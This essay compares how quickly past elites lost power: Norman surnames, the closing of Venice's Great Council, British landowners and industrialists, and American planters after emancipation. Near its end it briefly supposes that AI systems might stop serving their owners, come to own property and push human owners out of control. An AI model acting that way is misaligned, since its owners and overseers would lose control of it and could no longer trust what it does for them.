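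Most of the others survived by being useful to the new rulers. The survey lists 376 minor English servants of the king who together held land worth £886, and individually names a few richer ones, including Alric the cook and Croc the huntsman. Another 1,177 English people held land worth £1,498 as tenants of other lords. Across both groups, the average holding was worth about £1.50 a year. At Clumber in Nottinghamshire, a man called Ulfkell held a manor in 1066. Twenty years later he, or possibly a namesake, had one plough there as a tenant of Roger de Bully.

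### Norman surnames at Oxford and Cambridge

In *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2014) follow the new elite's surnames to find out how long it lasted. Many Norman landholders took their names from their home estates, and these names, such as Darcy, Mandeville and Talbot, stayed distinctive. Clark and Cummins compare the names' share of students at Oxford and Cambridge with their share of the population. A name held by 1 per cent of the population and 3 per cent of the students has a relative representation of 3. The figure falls towards 1 as the name loses its advantage.

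Cummins reports the results for three dates in a summary on a London School of Economics blog. The last column is a rough calculation of the average status those results imply, assuming that status follows a bell curve and that the universities take the top 1 per cent.

| Year | Over-representation | Relative representation | Average status, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
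| 1215 | about 1,500% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 1500 | over 400% | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2011 (Oxford only) | 28% | 1.28 | 0.1 |

Between 1215 and 1500 the Normans' average advantage fell by about half, and their over-representation fell by almost three-quarters. Both declines were slow. Most studies that compare parents directly with their children find correlations of 0.2 to 0.6 in income or education, and correlations that low would have erased nearly all of the Normans' advantage long before 1500.

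Clark and Cummins explain the difference by luck. They assume that each family has an underlying status, of which a fraction b passes to the next generation, and that a person's education depends on this status plus chance. The correlation between the education of individual parents and children is then

b / (1 + v)

where v is the variance of the chance part, on a scale where underlying status has a variance of 1. If b is 0.8 and v is 1, the correlation is only 0.4. But in the average of a large group with the same surname, good and bad luck cancel out, so the group keeps 80 per cent of its advantage.

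Clark and Cummins put persistence between 0.70 and 0.90 per generation in the published abstract. That range implies a half-life of 58 to 197 years. The estimates for separate groups of names vary even more.

| Surnames | Persistence (b) | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Norman, whole period | 0.93 | 287 |
| Norman, since 1800 | 0.82 | 105 |
| Wealthy landowners who died in 1236–99 | 0.90 | 197 |
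| English place names, such as Atherton | 0.83 | 112 |
| Rare names of students in 1800–29, followed since 1830 | 0.73 | 66 |

The 0.93 estimate is probably too high. Between 1881 and 2002, the share of the population with English place-name surnames fell by 20 per cent, while the share with Norman surnames fell by only 6 per cent. Clark and Cummins suspect that successful families adopted Norman names because they sounded aristocratic, which would make the original families seem to have kept their status longer than they did. So they think the place-name surnames give a better estimate for the centuries before 1800.

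The medieval data are also sparse. The database has only 260 students for 1200 to 1229, and Norman names probably belonged to less than 0.2 per cent of the population. A relative representation of 16 therefore means fewer than ten students. The population share is also an estimate, because Clark and Cummins projected it backwards from marriage records that begin in 1538.

### The dispute over surnames

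Torche and Corvalan (2016), in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*, object that a surname average does not measure the mobility of individuals. They show that persistence in a whole population is a weighted average of two parts:

overall persistence = (w × persistence within groups) + ((1 − w) × persistence between groups)

Here w is the share of the parents' inequality that exists within groups. If w is 95 per cent, persistence within groups is 0.4 and persistence between groups is 0.8, then overall persistence is only 0.42. Surname studies would report 0.8, although most of the inequality is between people who share a surname.

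Torche and Corvalan also doubt Clark's suggestion, in his book *The Son Also Rises*, that the averages reveal an inherited family competence. A group can stay rich or poor because of its contacts or how others treat it. In the United States, Clark's low-status groups include Native Americans and the descendants of Black people who arrived before the Civil War, so discrimination is an obvious alternative explanation. In Torche and Corvalan's simulations and American data, persistence between groups could be higher than individual persistence, about the same or lower, depending on which groups they compared.

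The economist Gary Solon, quoted in Kling's *Gary Solon on Gregory Clark*, also denies that Clark has found a universal law. Other studies of group averages, including some that use surnames, have often produced much lower estimates. In *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) tested the main methods on Finnish and American records and found that what the results mean depends on the samples, including how much the parent and child samples overlap.

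Clark and Cummins had answered some of these objections in advance. They left the 1800–29 generation out of their estimate, because choosing rare names that appeared at Oxford or Cambridge in those years picks out families that were lucky at the time. To check that they had not just found a university "club", they followed the same names through probate records, which covered 15 per cent of adults in the late nineteenth century and 47 per cent by 1950–66, and found a persistence in wealth of 0.78. On the difference between individuals and groups, Clark, Cummins and colleagues (2015) reply in *Surnames* that names reveal "a different, more fundamental type of mobility" than the usual methods do.

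The probate test is a good answer to the objection that the universities are a special case. It does not show why the advantage lasts, because inherited ability, family contacts and the prestige of a name could each produce the same averages. Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), in *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, find that surname methods need not reproduce the correlation between parents and children but can still provide evidence about long-run persistence.

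An elite's half-life depends on how long its descendants stay ahead as a group, so the group average is the relevant measure. The critics' strongest point here is about the choice of names, but this is less of a problem for the Normans because Clark and Cummins took their names from a list of landholders in 1086 and did not choose them for their later success. Allowing for adopted names, a persistence of about 0.8 and a half-life of roughly a century seem more believable than 0.93 and nearly three centuries.

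### Status and power

In 1086 the king and his mostly Norman followers held more than 90 per cent of the land by value, along with the castles and most of the important offices. In 2002 about 0.5 per cent of the population had Norman surnames. Being over-represented by 28 per cent gives them roughly one extra place for every 750 students. Cummins told The Independent (*Are you of the Pemberley Darcys?*) that Norman names are also over-represented in medicine, law and politics. People with these names have a small average advantage in getting good jobs, but the Conquest no longer gives them authority over anyone.

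The surname figures also don't show when the loss of power happened. A baron whose estates the king had confiscated might still have educated grandsons, who would count as evidence of persistence. Medieval universities were also closely tied to the Church, so attending Oxford in 1215 is a poor measure of who commanded soldiers or advised the king.

In an earlier paper, *Was There Ever a Ruling Class?*, Clark drew nearly the opposite conclusion from surnames. He described England from 1250 to at least 1860 as a society "without persistent social classes", because every group eventually moved towards the average. In the later estimates, groups still move towards the average, but much more slowly. The Crown's claim to be the source of all landholding lasted longer than the power of most of the families it had enriched.

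## Venice and the closing of its Great Council

Venice's merchants grew rich through trade, unlike the Normans, who took other people's land. For about three centuries, trade kept bringing new families into government. Between 1297 and 1323, the families then in government made their position hereditary. People worried about an AI elite have in mind the same sequence, in which growth lifts new people into the elite and they then change the rules to keep others out.

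*International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) argues that trade first enriched a broad group of Venetian merchants, who limited their ruler's power, and later made a few of them rich enough to close the Great Council to the rest.

### How merchants limited the doge

Venice's head of state was the doge. In principle Venetians elected him, but every doge from 810 to 1032 was related to another doge, and most came from three dynasties.

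Trade grew faster after the Byzantine Empire retook Crete and Cyprus in the 960s, which made the eastern Mediterranean safer for Christian ships. Puga and Trefler look for newly rich merchants among the people who endorsed the doge's documents, because endorsing one was a mark of standing. A document from 960 had 65 endorsers, and one from 982 had 128. In three documents from these years, an average of 59 per cent of the endorsers came from families that appear in no earlier Venetian record. Few earlier records survive, so some of these families may not have been new.

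In 1032 Domenico Flabanico, a silk merchant who had led a revolt, became doge. From then on, doges could not appoint their successors and had to accept the decisions of two judges. Trade grew faster again after 1082, when Byzantium gave Venice duty-free access to 23 ports and a Venetian quarter in Constantinople in return for naval help.

In 1171 the Byzantine emperor seized about 10,000 Venetians and held them for ransom. The doge sent a fleet to free them, but it failed, and a crowd murdered him in May 1172. The leading merchants then set up the Great Council, a parliament that only a limited group could join. It chose six councillors to supervise the doge, who by 1192 could do almost nothing without their approval.

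### The commenda

A voyage to Constantinople needed a lot of money, and a lender could not easily use the cargo as security because it sailed out of sight. Merchants solved this with the commenda, which Venetians called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed at home supplied money or goods, which a travelling merchant took abroad to trade. If the voyage was profitable, the investor got back his capital plus three-quarters of the profit, and the traveller kept the rest. The investor bore any loss, up to the amount he had put in.

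In August 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, whose grandfather had been a Croatian slave, took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople on these terms. If he doubled the money, the investor would receive 525 pounds and Stagnario would keep 75. If pirates took the cargo, he would owe nothing. A successful voyage could return more than 100 per cent, so a lucky traveller could soon invest in other people's voyages. Stagnario was doing so by 1207, when he also held public office in Constantinople.

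Such careers were possible for many people, though the records don't show how many succeeded. Of the 266 commenda contracts that survive from 1073 to 1261, 46 per cent involved at least one merchant from a family with no known seat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

### Turnover before 1297

Council members served for a year. A board of nominators, usually four men, chose 100 of them, and many others sat because they held another office. Lists of members survive for most years between 1261 and 1296, and Puga and Trefler sorted the 8,178 legible names by family.

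At the start of this period, 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half. By 1293–96, 47 of the 162 had dropped out and 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. Several of the most successful newcomers appear in trading contracts. Some old families declined, including the Falier, who had produced two doges and fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

This works out at 1.2 per cent of families leaving each year, compared with only 0.14 per cent between 1323 and 1500. Half the families would have gone in about 57 years at the earlier rate and in about 500 years at the later one. The 1.2 per cent figure probably exaggerates the turnover, because a small family might hold a seat one year and none the next. Thirty-one families that had lost their seats before 1293 were back in the Council by 1323.

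### The laws of 1297 to 1323

*The Serrata of the Greater Council of Venice, 1282-1323* (Kohl, 2014) collects and translates the laws that closed the Council. It appeared after Kohl's death, with notes by the historian Reinhold Mueller, in *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (edited by Knapton, Law and Smith, 2014).

In October 1286 the Council voted on a bill to restrict membership of Venice's councils to men who had sat in one or whose forefathers had. Anyone else would have needed special approval. The bill lost by 82 votes to 48, with 10 abstentions.

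Historians call the law of February 1297 the Serrata, or "closure". It allowed anyone who had sat in the Great Council in the previous four years to stay if he won 12 votes in the Council of Forty, a smaller body that Puga and Trefler describe as controlled by older, powerful families. Three nominators could propose other men when the doge and his councillors asked them to, and these men also needed only 12 votes. The law did not mention ancestry. It was due for review after a year, and the Council extended it indefinitely in 1298. Later laws made entry much harder.

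| Year | What a newcomer needed |
|---|---|
| 1297 | Nomination and 12 votes in the Forty |
| 1300 | Permission from a majority of the Forty before nomination |
| 1307 | Permission from 5 of the doge's 6 councillors and 25 of the Forty |
| 1310 | Permission from 5 councillors, 30 of the Forty and a majority of the Great Council |
| 1315 | The same, but with two-thirds of the Great Council |
| 1323 | Proof of a right to sit through his father or grandfather |

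From 1317, an ineligible man who registered as a candidate risked a fine of 300 lire, or more than 90 gold ducats. In 1319 the Council abolished the nominators. Eligible young men could now enter early by drawing a golden ball in a yearly lottery, and the others could claim a seat at 25. The vote was 506 to 83, with 60 abstentions.

### Closure or enlargement

The reform of 1297 is hard to call a closure because the Council clearly grew afterwards. In 1286, 140 members voted on the hereditary bill, and in 1319, 649 voted on the lottery, though attendance varied. Puga and Trefler put the Council's average size at 415 in 1261–96 and estimate that it had reached about 950 by 1323, based on votes cast and an allowance for absent members. Of the 257 families in the Council in 1323, 76 had no recorded seat between 1261 and 1296.

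*The enlargement of the great council of Venice* (Frederic Lane, 1971) examines this growth. A University of Padua lecture on Venetian government connects the growth with the war against Genoa, and argues that in a crisis Venetians preferred widening participation to giving a few people power. On this reading, the reform first secured the existing members' seats and brought in more families, and only gradually became a hereditary rule.

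Puga and Trefler think that the members admitted rich outsiders to stop them from leading a revolt. In a simplified form of their model, a council can safely shut newcomers out of politics if

λ × N ≥ M

N is the members' share of the population, M is the share who could otherwise hope to get rich enough for a seat, and λ is the number of outsiders one member can match in a fight while members control the state. Shutting outsiders out of the best trade harms nearly everyone else, so members must be able to defeat the rest of the population combined, which requires λ × N ≥ 1 − N. If λ is 4 and N is 10 per cent, members can defeat a middle group (M) of 30 per cent and so close the council to it, but they can't defeat the other 90 per cent combined. To close the trade as well, they must first admit enough people to reach 20 per cent of the population.

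The real Council was far smaller than that. Venice had about 110,000 inhabitants in 1300, according to *Trade, Traders, and Institutions in Late Medieval Venice (1291-1421)* (Carotenuto, 2025). If a quarter of them were adult men, the Council's 950 members made up about 3.5 per cent of those men, and each member would have had to match about 28 others. Most Venetians were probably less willing to fight over long-distance trade than the model assumes. Automated soldiers would raise λ, so an elite that had them could admit fewer rivals.

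The dates also don't fit the model perfectly. In the model, membership becomes hereditary before the Council grows, but most of the new families entered between 1297 and 1310, before the ancestry test was introduced in 1323. Lane's reading fits this order better. Still, some members had wanted a hereditary Council as early as 1286, and the rules for newcomers were already getting stricter in 1300, so the enlargement and the closure overlapped.

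Stanley Chojnacki, another historian of Venice, once argued that the Council stayed open for seven or eight decades after 1297. His critics replied that he had treated the whole period as uniform, although most of the new families arrived in its first few years. Mueller adds evidence from a list of officials in one government department. Members of small, little-known families appear regularly until 1317, but only one appears after 1323. This supports 1323 as the date of closure because it shows who held office, not only what the law said.

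The change was also easier to defend because it was gradual. Orlando (2021), in *Justifying the Serrata*, argues that the ruling class advanced the reform by containing the changes and disguising their extent.

Some Venetians resisted. In 1300, while armed supporters waited outside, a commoner called Boccono forced his way into the Council's chambers with 11 companions. The authorities hung their bodies in St Mark's Square. An armed rising in 1310 came closer to success, though historians disagree about whether its leaders opposed the reform or had personal motives. Within a month the government set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels. It became a permanent security service and had its own police force by 1319.

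### Who could still trade

Galleys carried the most valuable goods, such as silk and spices, and most had been privately owned. Between 1321 and 1329 Venice moved to convoys of state-owned galleys, which it leased at auctions where only nobles could bid. A 1324 law also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. This hurt people like the young Stagnario, who traded with other people's money, although the office that enforced the law operated for only about ten years in all.

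Puga and Trefler find that commoners (merchants from families outside the Council) took part in 51 per cent of surviving commenda contracts from 1241–61 and 27 per cent of those from 1310–23. They appear in only 1 of the 34 later contracts.

This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 34 of the later contracts come from one notary, a priest called Felice de Merlis. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts, from 1317–23, so the fairer comparison is a fall from 16 to 3 per cent. If his 78 contracts were shuffled at random between the two periods, a fall at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The auction rule is better evidence that the law excluded commoners from the galley business.

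In his thesis, Carotenuto also warns against extending the claim to trade in general. He finds that commoners and foreigners remained important in Venetian commerce, and that the state regulated trade without controlling it. Much of this trade was regional and used private ships. Puga and Trefler accept that commoners kept trading on less profitable routes, so they and Carotenuto disagree mainly about how important the galleys were.

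Over the next two centuries, control of the galleys narrowed even among nobles. Between 1495 and 1529, 12 families accounted for half of the shares invested in them. Puga and Trefler used records of 6,959 noble marriages to measure how well connected each family was. All 12 were in the top tenth by this measure in the fifteenth century, and every family in that tenth had been in the top quarter by Council seats before 1297. None of the families admitted during the enlargement became important in the marriage network.

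Many other nobles kept their rank but were left poor after the plague of 1348 and the wars with Genoa. They used their votes in the Council to get paid government posts, and in 1367 they won a law that gave the Council a say in all appointments, despite opposition from the richest families. A hereditary seat therefore protected a family's status and gave it some claim on public money, but it did not protect the family's wealth.

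### How long the nobility lasted

The Council admitted new families again when it needed money for war. In 1381 it ennobled 30 families that had helped to defeat Genoa at Chioggia. They included the sons of Bandin Garzoni, an immigrant grain merchant who had been one of the four richest men in the city. During the wars with the Ottomans between 1646 and 1718, more than a hundred other families bought admission, usually for 100,000 ducats each. The nobles kept control over who could join them, and they ruled until Napoleon conquered Venice in 1797.

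The formation and closure times depend on when the merchants can be said to have taken power.

| Measure | Merchants in power from 1032 | Merchants in power from 1172 |
|---|---|---|
| Formation, from the recovery of the sea routes by 969 | 63 years | 203 years |
| Closure, to the law of 1297 | 265 years | 125 years |
| Closure, to the ancestry test of 1323 | 291 years | 151 years |

The second column seems better, because in 1032 the merchants gained one office and some limits on it, while the Great Council gave them most of the government. The date of the Council's creation is also uncertain, since COVE's *The Serrata of the Great Council* places it in 1142. The best estimates are therefore about 170 to 200 years for formation and 150 to 180 for closure. The legal change itself took only 26 years, from the law of 1297 to the ancestry test. The hereditary nobility then ruled for 474 years.

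## British landowners and industrialists

When British industry began to grow quickly in the late eighteenth century, landowners owned most of the country's capital and controlled Parliament. They were well placed to use the law to shut newcomers out, as the families already in government had done in Venice, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years.

In May 2024 one writer on AI took this as a warning. British landowners owned the capital before their economy changed, but that did not secure their control afterwards. Owning the capital might likewise not let humans live as a kind of aristocracy once machines do the work, though people often assume it would. The writer compares humanity to the landowners and independent AI systems to the industrialists, but the same reasoning applies to people who are rich today and whoever gets rich next.

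### How owners can fall behind

Before industrialization, most capital was farmland, and its yield varied little. Factories, mines and railways earned higher returns and could expand much faster. An industrialist who started with little could therefore overtake a family with a large estate.

Landowners could in principle have kept up by buying a share of everything new, but most of the growth came from new firms in a few industries, and many of these firms had little need for outside investors. They began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. Investors today have a similar problem, because index funds hold listed companies and no fund holds every start-up.

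Even newcomers who needed the landowners' property could keep much of the gain. Suppose a field produces £100 a year beyond the tenant's costs. The landlord knows this from long experience and charges nearly £100 in rent. A manufacturer expects to make £1,000 a year, before rent, from a mill on the same field. The landlord knows little about mills, and other landlords have suitable fields, so the manufacturer might get the land for £120 and keep £880.

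Owners may also lose control of what they own. Managers know more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone with a tiny stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI systems that ran companies would be faster and better informed than a human board, so people could remain the legal owners long after they had stopped making the important decisions.

### Dilution

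Suppose old owners hold 50 per cent of a country's wealth, and total wealth doubles from 100 to 200. To keep their share, they would have to gain another 50. If they gain only 80 per cent of that, or 40, they end up with 90 out of 200, or 45 per cent. They are 80 per cent richer, but their share has fallen by a tenth.

If k is the fraction they earn of the growth that would keep their share constant, then after n doublings

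fraction of the original share left = ((1 + k) / 2)ⁿ

| Fraction earned (k) | Doublings until the share halves | Years, if wealth doubles every 35 years | Years, if wealth doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 138 | about 4,800 | 138 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 230 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 84 | 2.4 |

With total wealth doubling every 35 years, the old owners would lose half their share in 100 years if k, the growth in their own wealth per doubling, were about 57 per cent, and in 200 years if it were about 77 per cent. These are large leaks, of about 43 and 23 per cent. The writer argues that even a 1 per cent leak would eventually dilute the old owners, but total wealth would have to grow by a factor with 42 digits before their share halved.

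Faster growth can shorten an elite's half-life by diluting its share of wealth. Let k be the part of the new wealth in each doubling that goes to existing owners. If k is 80 per cent and wealth doubles every 35 years, the old owners keep about 91 per cent of their original share after a 30-year generation. If wealth doubles every year, they keep only 4 per cent. This assumes that newcomers capture the same part of each doubling however fast the economy grows. If the growth came from machines that the old owners already had, k could be close to 100 per cent, and the owners who saved most could even increase their share.

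### How long the landowners stayed on top

British landowners kept their land and political power well into the industrial age. In the 1870s, about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books. The share was 56 per cent in England and 93 per cent in Scotland. Landowners also had a solid majority in the House of Commons, made up almost all of the House of Lords, dominated the cabinet and usually supplied the prime minister.

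In *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*, the historian William Rubinstein shows how slowly industrial wealth entered the peerage, the titled families whose heads could sit in the House of Lords. He estimates that the Crown created 400 to 500 peerages between 1780 and 1880. Apart from 20 or 25 senior judges, no more than about 20 of the new peers had made their money in middle-class occupations. The first manufacturer among them was Edward Strutt, a cotton magnate who became Baron Belper in 1856. Strutt already had elite connections, having studied at Cambridge and married a bishop's daughter.

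Religion also kept many industrialists out of the peerage. Until the mid-1880s only Anglicans, and Presbyterians in Scotland, received peerages, while much of the northern business class belonged to other Protestant churches. Prime ministers then changed course quickly. Businessmen, including brewers, shipowners and newspaper proprietors, received nearly half of new peerages between 1880 and 1945.

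| Step | Year | Years after 1780 |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer first receives a peerage | 1856 | 76 |
| Businessmen begin to enter the peerage in numbers | 1880s | 100 to 109 |
| The Third Reform Act gives many more men the vote | 1884 | 104 |
| The House of Lords loses its veto over most laws | 1911 | 131 |

According to Rubinstein, the great landowners were still among Britain's richest men in 1914, and many remained so long afterwards. It is hard to tell when businessmen first outnumbered them at the top, because probate valuations in England and Wales left out most land until 1898. Until 1925 they also left out "settled" land, which a family had legally tied up for its heirs. A landowner's valuation could therefore be far below his actual wealth at death.

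It is also unclear whether industrialists ever held most top positions. A London Review of Books review of the standard history of the aristocracy's decline suggests that self-made rich men seemed to predominate among the new elite until about 1925, when the professional middle classes became the aristocracy's real successors. The industrial elite took about 100 years to form if the opening of the peerage marks its arrival, or about 130 if the defeat of the Lords does. It never became a closed elite. No law reserved high office for industrial families, and since 1958 most new peerages have ended with the holder's death.

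### Why landowners lost power

The standard history is David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). It follows about 7,000 landed men and their families, from dukes to squires with little more than a thousand acres, and places their decline after about 1880.

Cannadine traces the start of the landowners' decline to the Third Reform Act, according to First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay*. Parliament then strengthened tenants' rights, which made owning land less profitable. Meanwhile, cheap grain and meat from North and South America began a slump in British farm prices that lasted about 70 years. Elected county councils took over local government from landed magistrates. The Liberal politician David Lloyd George attacked the landowners' wealth and political power, and his threats to redistribute land frightened some great owners into selling early.

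Many of the buyers were businessmen. By one common estimate, about a quarter of the land in England changed hands between 1910 and 1924. That figure comes from a writer in the *Estates Gazette* in 1925, and a reviewer in the *London Review of Books* asks how he could have known. The reviewer accepts that there were massive land sales but criticises the book under review for giving thousands of figures about individuals and almost none about the class as a whole. For example, its long lists of aristocrats killed in the First World War suggest a lost generation, but four-fifths of those who served came home.

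Cannadine's causes also belong to different periods. Cummins (2019), in *Hidden Wealth*, puts the top rate of death duties, the taxes on what people left when they died, at about 10 per cent between 1894 and 1910 and 70 to 80 per cent between 1945 and 1958. Death duties therefore explain little of the loss of power before 1911, though they could have finished off many estates after the wars.

*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) raises a more serious problem for Cannadine's account. It uses probate valuations for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018 to test whether peers became poorer when farming declined. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet the average peer's fortune kept pace with the economy. Peers' fortunes began to decline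 only after the First World War, following the fall in the wealth of rich people generally.

This result is partly due to the records Bond and Morton use. Their figures exclude settled land throughout, so a fall in its price could not directly reduce a peer's measured wealth. They answer that rents from such land became the heir's personal wealth, which the valuations do include. If falling rents had ruined most peers, the damage should eventually have appeared in those valuations. This is good evidence that many peers already had other investments, but weak evidence of what their estates were worth.

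*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article on these records, finds that the businessmen who received new peerages were much richer than the old landed peers. Their wealth raised the average, which masked decline between the wars. But the industrial families' fortunes fell faster than those of the landed families, and the gap eventually disappeared.

The evidence suggests that many landowners lost political power before they lost their fortunes. They faced a mass electorate from 1884 and lost the Lords' veto in 1911, while the sharp fall in peers' personal wealth came after the First World War. This order suggests that landowners did not lose power simply because richer industrialists bought influence. Votes mattered at least as much as dilution, the decline in landowners' share of a growing economy, whether landowners gave way out of fear of revolution, as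 Acemoglu and Robinson argue, or for other reasons. Still, dilution may have weakened landowners for decades before they looked any poorer, because a class can remain very rich while its share shrinks.

### How landed families gained from industry

Industry often needed the land and minerals that landowners owned. From the eighteenth century, many peers profited from coal under their estates and developed docks, railways and housing on their land. The Grosvenor family owned land in west London that was almost worthless before it became Mayfair, Pimlico and Chelsea. As the family's income grew, its head rose from baron in 1761 to Duke of Westminster in 1874. The first duke was probably the richest man in Britain and left an estimated £14 million when he died in 1899.

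The Grosvenors also survived the period of heavy taxation. When the second duke died in 1953, the state took 80 per cent of his declared estate, or about £85 million in 2015 prices. By the late 1990s a later duke was again the richest man in Britain, with an estimated £4 billion. The family had put most of its fortune into a trust, which avoided inheritance tax.

Owners of ordinary farmland had fewer ways to adapt, partly because of how they had protected their estates. When an heir came of age or married, he usually signed a strict settlement with his father, which passed the land to the eldest son and made it as difficult as possible to sell any of it. This stopped an heir who gambled from ruining the family, but also made it harder to move money from wheat fields into railways when wheat became a bad investment. A modern trust can hold shares in many industries, so today's rich can protect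 a fortune without tying it to one asset.

Industrialists copied the landowners. The Wills family, which made its fortune in tobacco, had three millionaires just before 1914 and four more between the wars. The family bought country houses and estates across Somerset and Gloucestershire, and one member became Baron Winterstoke. Of the 236 businessmen who received peerages between 1880 and 1945, 52 left at least £1 million. Those 52 made up about a tenth of the male millionaires who died in Britain in that period. This resembles Michels's account, in which an old elite absorbs the new one, except that the landowners had lost most of their power by the time the two groups had merged.

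### How long the fortunes lasted

Peers remained rich on average. In The Conversation, Bond and Morton put their average fortune at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. These averages depend heavily on the richest peers, and inequality among peers has grown.

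Surnames give a broader test that does not depend on titles. *Intergenerational Mobility in England, 1858-2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2013) follows 21,618 people with 634 rare surnames through probate records. Two-thirds of its wealthier surnames came from Rubinstein's list of people who died between 1809 and 1839 and left at least £100,000. The 881 people on that list were about one in ten thousand of those who died, according to the London Review of Books. The list counts personal assets, so the study tracks rich families in general and cannot separate landowners from bankers or manufacturers.

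In 1858–87, people with the richest surnames left about 190 times as much wealth when they died as other people did, on a logarithmic average. In 1999–2011, they still left 3.6 times as much. Clark and Cummins estimate that 70 to 75 per cent of a family's advantage passed to each new generation, so the advantage halved every 58 to 72 years.

That half-life applies to the logarithm of wealth, so the fortunes themselves shrank much faster. A family with 100 times the average wealth falls to 10 times the average after one half-life and about three times after two. The descendants of Victorian millionaires are therefore often comfortable but not rich enough to influence a government.

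The persistence of wealth within families hardly changed when taxes rose. The top rate of inheritance tax was about 4 per cent for people who died between 1858 and 1887, and it averaged 69 per cent for those who died between 1960 and 1993. Clark and Cummins expected such a tax to make rich families move towards average wealth faster, but they found no sign that it did. Families may have passed on education and contacts that the state couldn't tax, or hidden money before they died.

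Cummins (2022), in *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, estimates how much of their inheritance English elites hid. He adds up what each rare-surname family declared before 1920, when taxes were low, and calculates what that money should have become after investment returns, taxes and wartime losses. He then compares the result with what the family later declared. By this measure, elites hid about 35 per cent of their inheritance. "Hidden" includes legal trusts and gifts as well as tax evasion.

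The method cannot directly distinguish a hidden fortune from one the heirs spent. It assumes that, across many families, new earnings cancel out spending. But families with more hidden wealth by this measure were also more likely to appear in leaked records of offshore companies, to live in expensive postcodes and to send children to Oxford or Cambridge. This makes it unlikely that they had spent all the missing money.

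Wealth in Britain became less concentrated during the twentieth century, but hidden wealth means the fall was smaller than declared wealth suggests. The richest 1 per cent's share of declared wealth fell from over 75 per cent in 1900 to under 20 per cent by 1970. Cummins compares family groups and finds that hidden wealth accounts for at least 28 per cent of the decline. If the same correction applied to individuals, the richest 1 per cent's share would have fallen to about 35 per cent instead of 20.

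Having rich parents still improves a person's chances of reaching a high position. In *Born to rule*, Reeves and Friedman studied more than 125,000 members of the British elite since the late 1890s, mainly using the directory *Who's Who*. They found that people born into the richest 1 per cent are as likely to join the elite now as they were 125 years ago. Prospect reports that such families have supplied about a fifth of the elite throughout the past 150 years. The families in the richest 1 per cent change over time, however, so their share of the elite could stay constant even if many of them were replaced.

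The Duke of Buccleuch's family stayed rich long after landowners stopped ruling Britain. Around 1990 the Duke still divided his year between three great country houses and a house in London, much as his ancestors had in the eighteenth century, but according to the London Review of Books he had no political influence. One reader of the 2024 argument objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the owners' side. It does if owners want only to keep their families comfortable, but not if they want to keep governing. British nobles also fared better than those in France and Russia, where many lost their property in revolutions and some were killed.

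### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The British case best shows the risk of owning the wrong assets. Houses, government bonds or shares in older companies might do no better in an AI boom than wheat land did in the 1880s. If the best new companies funded rapid growth from their own profits, ordinary investors might be able to buy shares only after most of the gain. They would also have less time to move their money if wealth doubled faster.

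The comparison becomes weaker once machines can do everything. Strutt and the Wills family kept the profits of their businesses, but an AI system's profits would go to the investor who owned it, so outsiders might stop rising into the elite. Another reader imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers worked to make them richer. The aristocrats would then probably have kept their share.

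That reply assumes that AI systems reliably serve their owners. If AI systems could own property, a possibility Mowshowitz considers, they could quickly reduce human owners' share of it. But this turnover would not help poorer people rise, because the new owners would be machines. The old human elite would lose its position along with everyone else.

Before full automation, people can still found companies and take a share of the growth. British history gives good reason to expect the founders and early investors of successful AI companies to overtake some of today's rich. If full automation followed, those founders would become the established owners, and there might be no human newcomers to reduce their share of wealth.

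## American planters and industrialists, 1860 to 1940

British landowners declined slowly as industry outgrew farming. Slaveholders in the American South lost their most valuable property within a few years, because the Civil War of 1861 to 1865 ended slavery and almost none of them were compensated. In the same decades, railways, oil, steel and finance created a new group of very rich people, mostly in the North. This section uses the planters to test whether an elite can recover from expropriation, and the industrialists to test how fast a democracy can respond to a new elite.

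### What slaveholders lost

About half of Southern wealth in 1860 consisted of enslaved people, though only 21 per cent of white households owned any. Emancipation wiped out that wealth. The war also lowered land prices and ruined lenders, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of emancipation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) instead compares slaveholding families with Southern families that were just as rich in 1860 but owned fewer slaves or none.

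In the working-paper version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) searched the 1870 census for about 976,000 white heads of household from the 1860 census, using name, age and state of birth. They found about 200,000. They also traced 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. Most of the people they could not trace had names too common to match, or a clerk had recorded only an initial. The people they could trace were richer than average, so they gave extra weight to the kinds of household that were harder to find.

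A separate census list named the slaveholders, but Ager and colleagues could match only 32 per cent of its entries to the main census. For the larger sample, they therefore used surnames to estimate how likely a person was to have owned slaves. Someone named Barksdale, for example, was more likely to have owned slaves than someone named Bentley.

Near the top of the wealth distribution, households with slaveholding surnames had about 15 per cent less wealth in 1870 than equally rich households without them. The true cost of emancipation was higher, because surnames are an imperfect guide. By the working paper's estimate, about 80 per cent of the first group owned slaves and so did 40 per cent of the second. The loss for an actual slaveholder is then

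15% / (0.80 − 0.40) ≈ 38%

In the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Leah Boustan gave different figures for the published version of the paper. She put the extra loss at about 20 per cent for slaveholders in general and 50 to 70 per cent for the largest.

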